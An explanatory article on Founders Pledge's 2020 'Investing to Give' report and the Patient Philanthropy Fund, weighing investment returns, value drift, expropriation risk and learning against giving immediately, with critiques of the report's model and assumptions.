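# Founders Pledge's "Investing to Give" report and the creation of the Patient Philanthropy Fund

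## The question the report set out to answer

Investing to give means investing money now with the intention of donating it and its returns later. In its *Investing to give report* (2020), the charity Founders Pledge tried to estimate whether this does more good than donating immediately. It wanted to know because it was considering a fund that would hold its members' donations for years, perhaps for centuries. It launched one, the Patient Philanthropy Fund, in 2021.

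Founders Pledge advises entrepreneurs on giving. Its members promise to give charity a share of what they make from their companies, and the organisation looks for places where the money might do the most good. It grew out of Founders Forum, a European network of technology entrepreneurs, in 2015. By January 2025, according to Founders Pledge's *Our story*, it had over 2,000 members, who had pledged more than $10 billion and donated over $1 billion. Someone who sells a company can receive a very large sum all at once, so the timing of gifts matters more to these donors than to people who give small amounts from a monthly salary.

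Sjir Hoeijmakers, then a senior researcher at Founders Pledge, led the study and later the effort to create the fund, according to the organisation's *Sjir Hoeijmakers* page. He also co-founded the Dutch branch of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. He has since moved to Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge at least a tenth of their income.

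### Franklin's two bequests

The report opens with Benjamin Franklin, who left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia. According to Founders Pledge, he got the idea from a parody of his almanac by the French mathematician Charles-Joseph Mathon de la Cour. The parody, *Testament de M. Fortuné Ricard*, is the mock will of an arithmetic teacher whose money grows for hundreds of years and then pays for utopian projects. Franklin thanked Mathon de la Cour for the suggestion and took it up. Founders Pledge wrote that the cities could spend the money only "a full 200 years after his death". In 1990, Boston received $5 million and Philadelphia $2.3 million.

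Franklin's actual terms were different. In his *Codicil to his Will* (1789), he told each city to lend its £1,000 at 5 per cent a year, in sums of £15 to £60, to married tradesmen under 25 who had finished an apprenticeship. At that rate, £1,000 becomes about £131,000 in a century. The managers were then to spend £100,000 on public works, such as bridges, aqueducts and baths, and lend the other £31,000 for a second hundred years, after which he expected it to have reached £4,061,000. So about three-quarters of the money could be spent after 100 years, and only the rest had to wait 200. A commenter on Founders Pledge's January 2020 forum post had described this split correctly, nine months before the report came out.

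Both cities spent money at the halfway mark, though Boston was slow to do so. Franklin's heirs sued in 1891 and lost. In 1894 about $329,000 went to the city treasurer to build a technical school, and it stayed there while the courts decided who the lawful managers were. The school opened in 1908, according to Swett's *Guide to the Franklin Fund records*. Philadelphia's money helped create a science museum, according to The Franklin Institute's *Benjamin Franklin's Donor Story*.

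Accounts of the final sums differ a little. Butterfield (1990), in *Franklin invents $6.5 million squabble*, put the combined value of the two funds at $6.5 million, somewhat less than the total of Founders Pledge's figures. Boston's share then went back to court until December 1993, when the state's highest court awarded nearly $5 million to the city and the state, as Nealon (1993) reported in the *Boston Globe*. The court rejected a competing claim from the technical school built with the first payout.

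The example is still useful after these corrections, but it differs somewhat from the fund that Founders Pledge had in mind. Franklin's money helped young tradesmen from the first year, most of it was due to be spent halfway through the term, and he set both spending dates in advance. The Founders Pledge fund would hold ordinary investments, and its managers would choose when to give. Franklin's example still shows the effect of compound interest, and perhaps the risk of lawsuits.

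### Why a patient donor might wait

Compound interest can give a donor more money to donate later, but the cost of doing good may rise too. The argument that prompted Founders Pledge's project compares these two rates of growth. It comes largely from Philip Trammell, an economics researcher at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute. The economist Robin Hanson had urged people to invest for later giving well before Trammell, who added an explanation of why a donor should expect to do more good that way.

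Economists use "pure time preference" to mean wanting a benefit sooner merely because it is sooner. Trammell (2018), in *RPTP Is a Strong Reason to Consider Giving Later* (RPTP stands for "rate of pure time preference"), supposes that the market pays 7 per cent a year. If investors were perfectly patient, a unit of welfare would have to cost about 7 per cent more next year than this year, since otherwise they would move their spending from one year to the other. If they instead discount their own future welfare at 2 per cent, then 2 of the 7 points merely compensate them for waiting, and the cost of welfare is rising at only 5 per cent. A donor who cares equally about people at both dates doesn't need that compensation but still earns it by investing.

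If $100 buys 100 units of welfare today and grows to $107 in a year, while the cost of a unit rises to $1.05, the donor can then buy almost 102 units. At the same annual rates, the money would buy about 21 per cent more welfare than today after ten years, and between six and seven times as much after a century.

The cost of helping a particular group can rise faster than market returns for a while, and Trammell mentions the world's poorest as a possible case. He argues that this can't continue indefinitely, because a donor can always give money to ordinary investors to spend on themselves, and the cost of producing welfare that way rises at only 5 per cent. This seems to imply that a donor should invest forever and never give anything. Trammell answers that the opportunity to invest profitably must end some day, and that the donor should spend just before it does. It could end because someone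 is about to seize the money, because people have grown so rich that good investments have run out, or because the world is ending.

The argument depends heavily on whether people really are impatient, and Trammell thinks this is where it is most likely to fail. People who seem impatient may mostly doubt that a future payoff will ever arrive. One reader asked him why financial advisers ask clients about their risk tolerance but never about their time preference. He granted that this was evidence against him, though he still thought the evidence overall favoured real impatience. Another reader pointed out in September 2020 that safe investments have sometimes lost money after inflation. If the return from waiting alone is that small, much of the 7 per cent must be compensation for risk, and the illustration above overstates the return from patience.

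There is also a moral objection. In *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, Bouchard (2025) imagines a donor who gives $10 billion to poor people, who then put it in an index fund and earn 7 per cent a year. Before costs, they would end up with as much as a patient foundation would have had. If they would rather spend the money sooner, a donor who holds it back is overruling them. A patient donor more or less has to accept this, because the gain in Trammell's example comes from giving later welfare the same weight as present welfare, which the recipients may not do.

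Trammell extended the argument to donors who share a cause with others in *Discounting for patient philanthropists* (2020). Impatient funders spend early, leaving less for later years. If each extra dollar spent in a given year does less good than the one before, a patient donor often does best to invest everything until rich enough to subsidise the others' later spending. The relative gain grows without limit as the patient donor's share of total funding shrinks. Trammell concludes that on standard assumptions patient philanthropists should invest most of their resources in most circumstances. In *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (2021), however, he finds that less patient funders have a first-mover advantage, because they can spend early and leave the patient donor to cover the later years.

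Trammell limited the 2018 argument to people who mean to raise welfare at about the time they spend, which excludes anyone funding research. He also thought another consideration should matter far more than that argument, namely that donors know so little about the long-run effects of their gifts that waiting to learn more is very valuable. *When should an effective altruist donate?* (2019), by the philosopher William MacAskill, considers the choice more broadly. According to a summary by Riley Harris, one of the considerations MacAskill ranked highest is whether donors have unusually good chances to invest in growing a movement. In the report, the value of learning more became the most important argument for waiting, and the chance to grow a movement became the main rival to that argument.

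### From forum post to report

In January 2020 Founders Pledge announced on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, that it was considering a fund that would invest donations by default, potentially for centuries or millennia. The fund would make a grant only when there was a strong case that the grant would do more for the long-term future than keeping the money invested. The post gave three reasons why waiting might do more good. The fund could profit from other people's impatience. It could also profit from their dislike of risk, to the extent that an altruist should price risk differently from the market. Finally, it would have more time to learn which grants do the most good.

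The post set three worries against these points. The present might be one of the most influential times in history, in which case money can do more now than it will later. The fund might lose its assets to legal change or a catastrophe (expropriation risk). And the people running it might become less competent or come to want the wrong things. Founders Pledge said it was very uncertain about all six points. Even so, before starting the research, it thought there was a more than 50 per cent chance that a well-governed fund, if the law allowed one, would be among the best giving opportunities it knew of for the long term.

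The project paused for some months. When it resumed in July, Hoeijmakers published a working post, *The case for investing to give later* (2020), and stressed that the views in it were his own. He narrowed the question to whether one donor with less than $100 million, who can't coordinate with anyone else, should spend this year or invest for the next few. Trammell studies the separate problem of how fast a whole community of donors should spend. Hoeijmakers sorted the considerations into seven factors, put rough guesses on them, and estimated a multiplier of about 1.01 for investing for one year and far more than 10 for ten years.

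Both numbers can be right because of what Hoeijmakers calls parameter uncertainty. If the yearly multiplier is certainly 1.01, the ten-year multiplier is 1.10. Suppose instead that the yearly multiplier is either 1.21 or 0.81, with equal odds, and stays the same for the whole decade. The average after one year is still 1.01, but after ten years the good case gives 6.7 and the bad case 0.12, for an average of 3.4. A wider range of guesses raises the average further, until a few extreme cases determine it. Hoeijmakers ran his model in Guesstimate, a spreadsheet tool that draws thousands of random values for each input, and found that repeated runs gave ten-year figures anywhere from 13 to 13,000.

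He told readers to take the estimates "with a huge grain of salt" and asked for criticism. Several commenters thought the guesses he had labelled conservative were too optimistic, and within days he revised some of them. One raised a harder problem, which was that the model sampled investment growth and diminishing returns to giving independently. Its average therefore came mostly from very unlikely cases in which effective altruists' funds grow explosively and yet an extra dollar does almost as much good as before.

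Founders Pledge published the finished report on 30 October 2020. By then Hoeijmakers had replaced most of the guesses with extrapolations from historical data and surveys of experts, and had reduced the seven factors to three.

### Mary and the three factors

The report's test case is a fictional member called Mary, who has $1 million. She cares about others regardless of where or when they live, and she wants the highest expected long-term impact, so she will accept a high chance of failure for a small chance of an outsized result. She can give the money now to the best opportunity that Founders Pledge can find. Or she can put it in a fund that holds stock-market index funds for ten years and then gives to the best opportunity Founders Pledge can find at that point. The impact ratio is the expected good of the second course divided by the good of the first:

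Impact ratio = financial returns factor × persistence factor × cost-effectiveness factor

The financial returns factor is the multiple by which the invested money grows over the ten years. The persistence factor is the share of the money's value left after any loss of assets and value drift. Value drift is a change in the aims of the donor or the fund's managers that sends the money somewhere less valuable or keeps it from charity. The cost-effectiveness factor is how much good a dollar donated in ten years does compared with a dollar donated today, given the best opportunities Mary's advisers can find at each time.

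To take an invented example, if the money doubles, a tenth of its value is lost along the way, and a dollar does half as much good in ten years as it does now, the ratio is 2 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.9, and Mary should give today. If the first two numbers stay the same, she should wait as long as a dollar in ten years does at least 56 per cent as much good as a dollar now.

Each factor is a range of possible values, so the model estimates both the probability that the ratio exceeds 1 and the ratio's average. A strategy that usually loses slightly but occasionally wins enormously can have a high average ratio and a low probability of exceeding 1. Mary cares about the average, and Founders Pledge gives that figure more weight.

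The formula leaves out a lot, mostly on purpose. The largest omission is investment-like giving, which means gifts made now whose main effect is to make more money or people available for the best opportunities later. Such a gift might, for example, help persuade a like-minded person to invest to give when they would otherwise have given nothing. Founders Pledge thought that investment-like giving could in principle match or beat the stock market. A ratio above 1 therefore means that investing is better for Mary than ordinary giving, but it may not be better than investment-like giving.

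The fixed ten years are artificial too. A real investor can give in any year, whereas money given today can't be used later. A ratio below 1 at ten years wouldn't show that giving now is best, since some other date might be better still. The fixed date also rules out "watch then pounce", a strategy Founders Pledge takes from MacAskill's paper, in which the donor stays invested until an unusually good opportunity appears and then funds it. The model doesn't cover riskier investments with higher expected returns, such as venture capital or borrowing to buy shares. It also doesn't cover budgets above about $100 million, at which one donor's timing starts to affect how much good everyone else's money does. Founders Pledge also looked at management costs, the effects of the investments themselves and correlations among the three factors, and judged that none of these was strong enough to change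 the conclusion.

The formula has no factor for Trammell's argument from time preference. Founders Pledge presents the argument as a separate theoretical case that helps explain why investment returns are so high and suggests that humanity as a whole spends too much in the present. A reader who doubts that people are impatient can still use the formula, because it takes market returns as given, whatever their cause.

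## Whether the money grows and keeps its purpose

The executive summary of "Investing to Give" gives Founders Pledge's conclusions on the first two factors, financial returns and persistence, but no yearly rates of loss or value drift. The rates below come from Hoeijmakers's working post of July 2020, and the report's final inputs may differ.

### Investment returns

In *The case for investing to give later*, Hoeijmakers started from the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, which had returned about 7 per cent a year after inflation since 1926. He thought this too high as a general guide, because the American market was among the most successful. Others did much worse, and a few, such as the Rio de Janeiro exchange, ceased to exist. The bank Credit Suisse tried to correct for this and found a return of about 5 per cent a year on global shares from 1900 to 2019. Hoeijmakers took 5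 per cent as a conservative figure for index funds. He then assumed that a skilled investor could earn 7 per cent by accepting more risk, for example by borrowing to buy shares, and used that rate in his spreadsheet. Over ten years, a dollar grows to $1.63 at the lower rate and $1.97 at the higher one.

Some readers thought even 5 per cent was too high. One of them, an investor, accepted it as a starting point but wanted to adjust it for current interest rates. Safe investments had paid around 2 per cent after inflation for much of the period behind the historical average, but in 2020 they paid below minus 1 per cent. If shares earn the same premium over safe investments as before, their expected return drops from 5 per cent to about 2. The estimate would rise again if interest rates did, so it seems to need regular revision rather than a permanent cut to 2 per cent.

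Another commenter thought growth of 2 to 4 per cent a year was reasonable over centuries and anything from 5 per cent up was aggressive. The world economy grew by 3.5 per cent a year from 1960 to 2019, and a fund that pays nothing out and always grows faster than the economy must eventually own all of it. At 7 per cent growth against 3.5, a fund's size relative to the economy doubles about every 21 years, so a fund worth a millionth of the world's annual output would match the whole of it in a little over 400 years. This limit doesn't affect Mary's ten years, but it rules out 7 per cent as an assumption for a fund meant to last for millennia.

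Borrowing to raise the return is dangerous much sooner. American shares fell by nearly 90 per cent in three years during the Great Depression, and a fund that had borrowed a dollar for every dollar of its own would have lost everything once they had halved. Even a fund that survived would have faced enormous pressure to switch to safer investments near the bottom. The commenter's more recent example was Harvard, whose endowment tried a modest 5 per cent of borrowing in the 2000s and suffered for it in the financial crisis. Size is a problem too. Yale's endowment earned about 9.5 per cent a year after inflation over two decades but only about 5.5 per cent over the most recent decade, which the commenter attributed to the endowment's growth and to other investors copying it.

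A third commenter replied that a fund can reassess its position every year, growing quickly while conditions are good and spending more or taking less risk when they worsen. The commenter added that the fund could grow many times over before it was as large as the Gates Foundation, and that even $100 billion in broad index funds wouldn't noticeably move world share prices. This answers the worry about outgrowing the economy well, but it is weaker on crashes, since a yearly review can't help a fund that has already lost everything. On crashes, the commenter mostly argued that larger gains come with large falls, and that managers would need the nerve to stay invested through them.

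In the final report, Founders Pledge avoided much of this argument by assuming that Mary holds index funds. It noted that many countries restrict how much investment risk a nonprofit can take, which could make borrowing or venture capital difficult for a charitable fund. It found that index investing had "quite reliably" made money, and that investors could typically double their money in a decade before inflation. With inflation at 2 per cent, that is a real gain of about 64 per cent over the decade, or roughly 5 per cent a year.

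### Losing the money

Hoeijmakers estimated a lower and an upper bound on expropriation risk. For the lower bound he used the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate, in *The Precipice*, of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe over the coming century, or about 0.2 per cent a year if spread evenly. Ord expects most of the danger to come from future technologies, so Hoeijmakers reduced the bound to 0.1 per cent for the present. For the upper bound he used the rate at which American nonprofits close, about 4 per cent a year. He argued that a fund should outlast the average nonprofit because it doesn't have to keep raising money, and because nonprofits close for many reasons besides losing their assets. The lower bound would cost Mary about 1 per cent of her money over ten years, and the upper bound about a third.

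He thought the real figure was much nearer the bottom of the range, because property rights looked stable and a donor might see a war coming and spend the money in time. He didn't count being forced to spend as a loss. One commenter disagreed with this, arguing that a fund that has to spend a lot in a hurry will probably spend it less well.

A more serious objection to the comparison with nonprofits was that they mostly close one at a time, for their own reasons, whereas war or hyperinflation can ruin every fund in a country at once. The commenter who raised this suggested asking how many nonprofit investors had come through the Great Depression with their assets intact. Hoeijmakers had at first only doubled his lower bound, from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent, to allow for catastrophes that would destroy a fund without ending civilisation. The commenter thought such catastrophes were far more common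 than this implied, and that 1 per cent was a realistic guess. Hoeijmakers largely agreed and changed his model.

Shared risks also make the historical record hard to interpret. In an online exchange, *Perhaps the many failed philanthropies were not meant to be permanent?*, two writers disagree about the waqf, an Islamic charitable endowment that can in principle last forever. One supposes that a wave of expropriation, such as a conquest, arrives on average once every 200 years, which gives a waqf a 0.7 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years. If someone splits it into a billion tiny waqfs and one conquest takes them all, a historian who counts a billion separate failures will conclude that survival is almost impossible. The other replies that endowments with separate managers, tasks and assets are separate cases, and that if all of them fail, this is some evidence about how durable waqfs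 are.

Both arguments have some merit. The failures show that separate management didn't protect the endowments, but a single conquest gives very little information about how often conquests happen. Splitting a modern fund among several charities in one country may therefore protect it from a bad manager but not from a bad government.

The timing of a loss also matters. Hoeijmakers noted that periods of impending war would probably offer better than average opportunities to do good. A commenter concluded that a fund could lose its money just when it would have been most useful, and suggested holding some assets that don't depend on the existing market order. If losses tend to come at such times, a 1 per cent chance of losing the fund reduces the good it can be expected to do by more than 1 per cent.

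### Losing the purpose

Hoeijmakers's three sources on value drift suggested that about 10 per cent of people in effective altruism drift away each year. He guessed an annual rate of 2 per cent for a strongly committed donor who uses a suitable legal vehicle. Such a donor could put the money in a donor-advised fund, an account that commits it to charity while the donor advises on where it goes, and appoint several trustees so that the plan doesn't depend on one person. His original spreadsheet gave 0.5 per cent as the best guess and 2 per cent as the cautious figure. He revised it after the commenter MichaelA objected that Hoeijmakers had no evidence for numbers so far below 10 per cent.

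In the dispute that followed, another commenter thought the 10 per cent figure was close to irrelevant, because it describes people who are free to change their minds, whereas donors can't take money back from a donor-advised fund. The commenter suggested estimating drift from the history of such funds instead. MichaelA agreed that this research would be valuable, but thought weak evidence was better than none. Without the data on individuals, he would have only a plausible story about why legal commitments should help, and his range for the yearly rate would run from nearly zero to nearly 100 per cent. He would keep his cautious guess close to 10 per cent. He also pointed to the "end-of-history illusion", in which people of all ages tend to believe that they have changed a great deal but won't change much more, so a donor's certainty about staying committed is not very good evidence that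 they will.

The other commenter conceded that 10 per cent might be the best available starting point. They suggested setting up a fund and adding money cautiously until it had a record of low drift, which they admitted could take a few generations.

Better data on individuals have appeared since. Whitfield (2025), in *Giving What We Can's 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation*, found that 59 per cent of people who had taken the 10 per cent pledge recorded a donation with the organisation in their first year, falling to about 30 per cent after five years. Those who kept recording donations gave a steady amount, about $8,500 a year, so the average per pledger roughly halved. Whitfield fitted a curve in which the share recording donations levels off at 28 per cent, and the gap above that level shrinks by 48 per cent each year.

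This reversed a finding in Giving What We Can's evaluation for 2020–2022, which had reported that average recorded giving rose with the age of the pledge because the increase in giving by those who stayed outweighed the drop-out. Whitfield had more data and left out the people who pledged between 2009 and 2012, whose gifts had grown over time in a way that later groups' had not. The levelling-off is also open to question, because a reader of the earlier evaluation reworked its figures and found that the larger, more recent groups were still shrinking by perhaps 5 per cent a year as they approached 30 per cent.

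Pledgers don't have to record their gifts, so some of those who disappear from the data may still be giving. Whitfield's surveys found no meaningful sign that most of them are. The database also overcounts some giving, because it keeps including a regular donation until the person who reported it cancels the entry. Correcting this could reduce estimated lifetime recorded giving by 20 per cent or more.

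On Whitfield's curve, the share of pledgers who record a gift falls by an average of about 7 per cent a year over the first decade, not far from the old figure of 10, but most of the fall comes in the first three years. A constant 10 per cent would leave only about 3 per cent of the original givers after 35 years, while Whitfield's curve leaves nearly half of those who gave in the first year, though it rests on only ten years of data. If people who invest to give behave similarly, a single yearly rate describes the risk poorly, because someone who has kept to the plan for five years is much more likely to continue than someone who started last month.

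Pledgers decide every year whether to give away some of their income, whereas Mary gives up her money once. The pledge data are therefore a strong reason not to keep the money in one's own account and promise to donate it later, but they are much weaker evidence of what trustees will do with money that already belongs to a charity.

Trustees can also drift from a donor's purpose. When Founders Pledge (2020) first proposed the fund, one commenter gave the Ford Foundation as an example, and another shared a *New Yorker* account of its history. Edsel Ford founded it in 1936 with $25,000, and shares left by him and his father Henry later made it the largest philanthropic organisation in the world. Conservatives complained for decades that an arch-conservative's fortune had ended up with liberals. John Olin, a conservative donor who died in 1982, ruled that his own foundation should not last forever,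 in case the same thing happened to it. But the Fords gave the shares largely to avoid more than $300 million in tax and keep control of the company, so it isn't obvious that they had a charitable purpose for later managers to abandon. Still, the foundation moved away from Henry Ford's politics even though the money stayed in a charity throughout.

### A dollar after ten years and after two hundred

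Suppose that shares return 5 per cent a year after inflation, that a fund has a 1 per cent yearly risk of losing its assets, and that it loses 2 per cent of its value to drift each year. A dollar's worth of giving is then multiplied by 1.05 × 0.99 × 0.98 each year, which is growth of about 1.9 per cent, and comes to about $1.20 after ten years. With drift at 10 per cent, it shrinks to about $0.51. The break-even rate of drift is a little under 4 per cent, which lies between Hoeijmakers's guess for a committed donor and the figure for individuals. Leaving aside any change in what a dollar can achieve, whether investing increases the value of Mary's gift may thus depend on which figure describes her better.

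Small differences in annual rates matter far more over long periods. Founders Pledge's *What the Patient Philanthropy Fund has achieved in its first three years* (2024) says that compound returns might multiply donors' giving by 750,000. It doesn't give a period, but a return of 7 per cent a year for 200 years produces that number. The table shows how much the number depends on the 7 per cent return and on losing nothing. The 3 per cent in the table covers both loss and drift, and all returns are after inflation.

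| Yearly return | Yearly loss and drift | $1 after 10 years | $1 after 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | none | $1.97 | about $750,000 |
| 7% | 3% | $1.45 | about $1,700 |
| 5% | none | $1.63 | about $17,000 |
| 5% | 3% | $1.20 | about $39 |
| 3% | none | $1.34 | about $370 |
| 3% | 3% | $0.99 | about $0.84 |

The 7 per cent figure is the American return. Hoeijmakers had rejected it in 2020 as a guide to index funds in general, and the Patient Philanthropy Fund holds a global index fund. Assuming a 5 per cent return and allowing for 3 per cent a year of loss and drift reduces the gain from 750,000-fold to about 39-fold. The $1,700 in the second row is an average that hardly any fund would end up with. If each year brings a 3 per cent chance of losing everything, only about one fund in 440 would last 200 years and have $750,000 for each original dollar, while the rest would have nothing.

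Founders Pledge made the same omission in its shorter-term projections, in which the fund's $2 million grows to about $16 million by 2054 and $128 million by 2084 without new donations. With 5 per cent annual growth and 3 per cent annual loss and drift, the expected values in those years are about $3.5 million and $6 million.

In the 2020 report, Founders Pledge found that persistence had the least influence of the three factors. It acknowledged meaningful risks, but thought a well-designed fund could mostly deal with them. The fund could be legally required to give its money to charity, and keeping it legally separate from Founders Pledge would protect its assets if something happened to Founders Pledge.

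This assumes that governments and courts will keep respecting the arrangement, and that the trustees will choose good successors. It also assumes that keeping money within the charitable sector prevents most of the damage from drift. This last assumption is doubtful if, as Founders Pledge thinks, the best charities do many times as much good as ordinary ones, because trustees could then obey the law and still waste most of the money's potential. The finding also depends on the ten-year horizon. Loss of 1 per cent and drift of 2 per cent a year remove about a quarter of the value in a decade, which is small compared with the uncertainty about what a dollar will achieve by then. Over 200 years, the same rates remove 99.8 per cent.

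## Whether later giving does more good per dollar

At the rates used above, a dollar that Mary invests is worth about $1.20 of giving after ten years. Investing does more good if a dollar given in ten years achieves more than about 83 per cent as much as a dollar given now. The cost-effectiveness factor estimates how the two compare, and it depends on which opportunities exist and how good the advisers are at finding them. Founders Pledge considered this factor both the most important and the most uncertain argument for investing to give.

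### Learning by waiting and learning by giving

The main reason to expect a later dollar to do more good is that people will know more about where to give it. Founders Pledge calls learning exogenous if it happens whether or not Mary gives now, and endogenous if her giving causes it. Suppose another foundation is already paying for a trial of a new health programme. Mary can read the results whenever they appear, so this learning is exogenous and gives her a reason to wait. If nobody will run the trial unless she pays for it, the learning is endogenous and gives her a reason to spend some of her money now. Founders Pledge's own research over the coming decade would go ahead without Mary's million, and Founders Pledge counted it as exogenous in a passage that a reader quoted under *Investing to Give* (2020), the forum version of the report.

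Hoeijmakers argued in *The case for investing to give later* that there was a lot left to learn. The charity evaluator GiveWell was 13 years old, Animal Charity Evaluators was eight, and Founders Pledge had been doing research for three years. He guessed that fewer than 200 people worked full time on how best to help the long-term future. People might also change their minds about what to aim for, as some did about animals after Peter Singer published *Animal Liberation* in 1975. But GiveWell had recommended broadly similar charities since 2012, so a young field doesn't always keep finding better things to fund.

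Hoeijmakers's July model put exogenous learning at 9.3 per cent a year, which makes a dollar do about 2.4 times as much good after ten years. One commenter pointed out that this input was much larger than all the others and that Hoeijmakers hadn't explained it. The commenter suspected that Hoeijmakers had extrapolated from technologies that get cheaper over time. But computer chips got cheaper because companies kept designing and making them, and Moore's Law began only after someone had built the first computers. If charities also improve mostly by doing the work, much of the learning depends on donors as a group funding that work, and a donor who waits is relying on others to give sooner.

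What a particular donor knows can also differ from what humanity knows, as MichaelA, the commenter who had questioned the value drift figures, pointed out in March 2021 in the discussion of *Investing to Give*. A donor who is making grants in a field has to keep up with it, and experts have more reason to talk to them. Someone who has waited ten years may find that the field has changed and that it's hard to tell which of its findings to trust. He thought this might favour giving a meaningful amount now. Mary has advisers to follow the research for her, but they too would probably learn less if they never made a grant.

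### Crowding and special moments

The factor falls as more money goes to the same opportunities, because donors usually fund the best projects first and each extra dollar tends to do a little less good. Mary's million is too small to have much effect, but the total given by like-minded donors matters. Hoeijmakers expected that total to rise, partly because the large grantmaker Open Philanthropy planned to spend more. He allowed for the value of an extra dollar to fall by 1 per cent a year, or 2 per cent on his cautious estimate. He doubled both figures after a commenter objected that funding could easily grow by half in five years, which should reduce the value of the next dollar by much more than 10 per cent.

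Even the doubled figures may be too low. Another commenter thought returns were closer to logarithmic than flat. If returns are logarithmic, the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to the total already spent, so 50 per cent more funding cuts that value by a third. Over five years, that is a fall of about 8 per cent a year, which would cancel nearly all of the 9.3 per cent from learning.

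Hoeijmakers replied that GiveWell's recommended charities had absorbed large sums for years with little sign of doing less per dollar. A commenter answered that those charities work in global health and foreign aid, where effective altruists add little to the vast amount already spent. In animal welfare and in reducing risks from AI, effective altruists provide a large share of all the money. Mary wants to help the long-term future, so her case seems closer to these two causes than to GiveWell's charities. But some projects, such as founding a global institution, may be possible only once donors have a lot of money between them.

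A dollar given later could also do less good if the present is unusually influential, a quality people in this debate call "hingeyness". Hoeijmakers noted that most arguments for this view are about the whole century or the next few centuries, so he expected the next few years to be about as influential as 2020. Rapid progress in AI has made that assumption harder to defend.

For donors who want to help people alive today, the risk of waiting is that the cheapest problems to solve will disappear. The World Bank projected that the number of people in extreme poverty would fall from 730 million in 2015 to 480 million in 2030, or 2.7 per cent a year. Yet GiveWell's lowest estimate of the cost of saving a life was $2,300 in both 2012 and 2019. The researcher Michael Dickens used a broader measure, which converts other benefits into equivalent lives saved, and found that the cost had dropped from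 $2,066 to $443. Hoeijmakers thought this drop came more from learning than from new opportunities. His best guess was that the cost of helping people was rising slowly, if at all.

### The expert survey

In the final report, Founders Pledge relied on experts to assess much of this factor. Most of those it surveyed on long-term giving thought exogenous learning would raise the value of a dollar more than anything else over the next ten years. They thought it very likely that learning would outweigh the factors that lower this value, such as a larger community of funders. Many also saw a meaningful chance that learning would make a dollar more than ten times as effective.

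Some of the experts disagreed. Founders Pledge thought there was a "somewhat plausible case" that cost-effectiveness would fall, mainly because new money could outweigh new knowledge. It also acknowledged important limitations in the survey's method and sample. The executive summary doesn't give the number or names of the experts who answered. Founders Pledge thanks 22 people there for discussion, advice and expertise, including Trammell, MacAskill, Hanson and Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, but doesn't say which, if any, took part in the survey.

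These forecasts are rather weak evidence on the factor that matters most. Nobody can predict a discovery in much detail before making it, and there is no long record of similar forecasts to check these against. If the respondents resembled the people Founders Pledge thanked, many of them study giving for a living and may overestimate how much their field will find. Still, they were probably right that a field with so few researchers had not found all its best opportunities by 2020.

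### An average of nine and a 30 per cent chance of doing worse

Founders Pledge combined the three factors and estimated a 70 per cent probability that Mary would do more good by investing than by giving now. On average, she would do nine times as much good. In the model, this ratio has a 90 per cent probability of falling between 0.1 and nearly 40. Founders Pledge repeated the analysis for two nearer-term aims, with input from GiveWell, Farmed Animal Funders and Animal Charity Evaluators.

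| Aim | Average impact ratio | Chance that investing does more good |
|---|---|---|
| Improving the long-term future | 9 | 70% |
| Reducing animal suffering | 4.2 | 60% |
| Helping people alive today | 2.1 | 50% |

Expected learning probably explains most of the difference. Research on helping people alive today is easier to do well, has had much more time and money, and can draw on decades of work in development economics, so fewer large surprises remain. Research on the long-term future had barely begun. The summary has no similar explanation for the animal figure, but it seems reasonable for it to fall between the other two, since the field is younger than global health and more concrete than the long-term future.

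A lopsided distribution can easily have both an average of nine and a 30 per cent chance of doing worse. A lognormal curve, a common choice for quantities that come from multiplying several uncertain factors, illustrates this, though it isn't Founders Pledge's own distribution. If 5 per cent of outcomes lie below 0.1 and 5 per cent above 40, the median is 2, so half the time Mary does less than twice as much good by waiting. The chance that the ratio exceeds 1 is about 65 per cent. The average is a little over 10, because the ratio can't fall below zero but can rise to 50 or 100.

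On this curve, the best 5 per cent of outcomes contribute more than half of the average. If those outcomes were worth nothing, the average would fall to about 4.5. If every outcome above 10, nearly a fifth of them, were worth nothing, it would fall to about 1.8. So investing still does better than giving now on average without its luckiest cases, though by much less than the headline figure. These calculations don't account for the possibility that the experts were too optimistic in general, which would lower the whole curve.

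Investment returns and learning therefore support different parts of the result. In an ordinary case a dollar does roughly as much good later as now, and Mary does more good by investing because she has more dollars to give. Founders Pledge named financial returns as the main reason for the 70 per cent probability and the cost-effectiveness factor as the main reason for the ninefold average. If each dollar she invests comes to between $1.20 and $1.63, and the factors are independent, a later dollar must do between five and a half and seven and a half times as much good on average to produce that ninefold figure. A reader who finds that hard to believe may still accept that investing does more good more often than not.

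### Problems with the model

The July model's ten-year average varied wildly between runs, but its extreme values were a much worse problem. A commenter on *The case for investing to give later* noticed that the yearly multiplier ran from about 0.84 at the 5th percentile to 1.3 at the 95th. Over ten years these compound to 0.17 and 14, but the model's upper figure was about 1,000. The commenter blamed a fat tail, meaning a small chance of enormous values. A fat tail can't fully explain the gap, because raising every draw to the tenth power keeps the draws in the same order, so the 95th percentile should still be 14. Either the model combined its inputs in some other way or the 1,000 was a different statistic.

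Another commenter argued against compounding the distributions, because the ten-year result depends heavily on the shapes the modeller picks for them, and nobody has good grounds for picking one shape over another. Good and bad years also tend to cancel out over a decade, so the commenter preferred to estimate a long-run average for each factor and discuss the uncertainty in words. Ordinary ups and downs do cancel out in this way, but Hoeijmakers's parameter uncertainty doesn't, because it concerns the long-run average itself. In October Founders Pledge avoided some of the difficulty by asking experts about the next ten years as a whole, and the top of its range was near 40.

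A more serious objection is that the July model drew investment growth and diminishing returns independently. In a hypothetical example, the funds are equally likely to grow eightfold or stay the same, and the good done per dollar is equally likely to stay the same or fall to an eighth. If the two are independent, the four combinations give 8, 1, 1 and 0.125, an average of about 2.5. If growth causes the fall, the only possible results are 8 × ⅛ and 1 × 1, which both equal 1, so waiting gains nothing.

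The commenter who raised this saw a similar correlation in present giving. If effective altruists do far more good than other donors, they probably do it by entering neglected areas, where the value of extra money falls fastest. A model that takes its high impact from neglected causes and its slow crowding from well-funded ones therefore combines two favourable assumptions that probably don't hold together. Correlation can also work in a donor's favour. Someone worried about AI could hold more shares in AI companies, which might do well in the futures where the risk is greatest and money is most useful.

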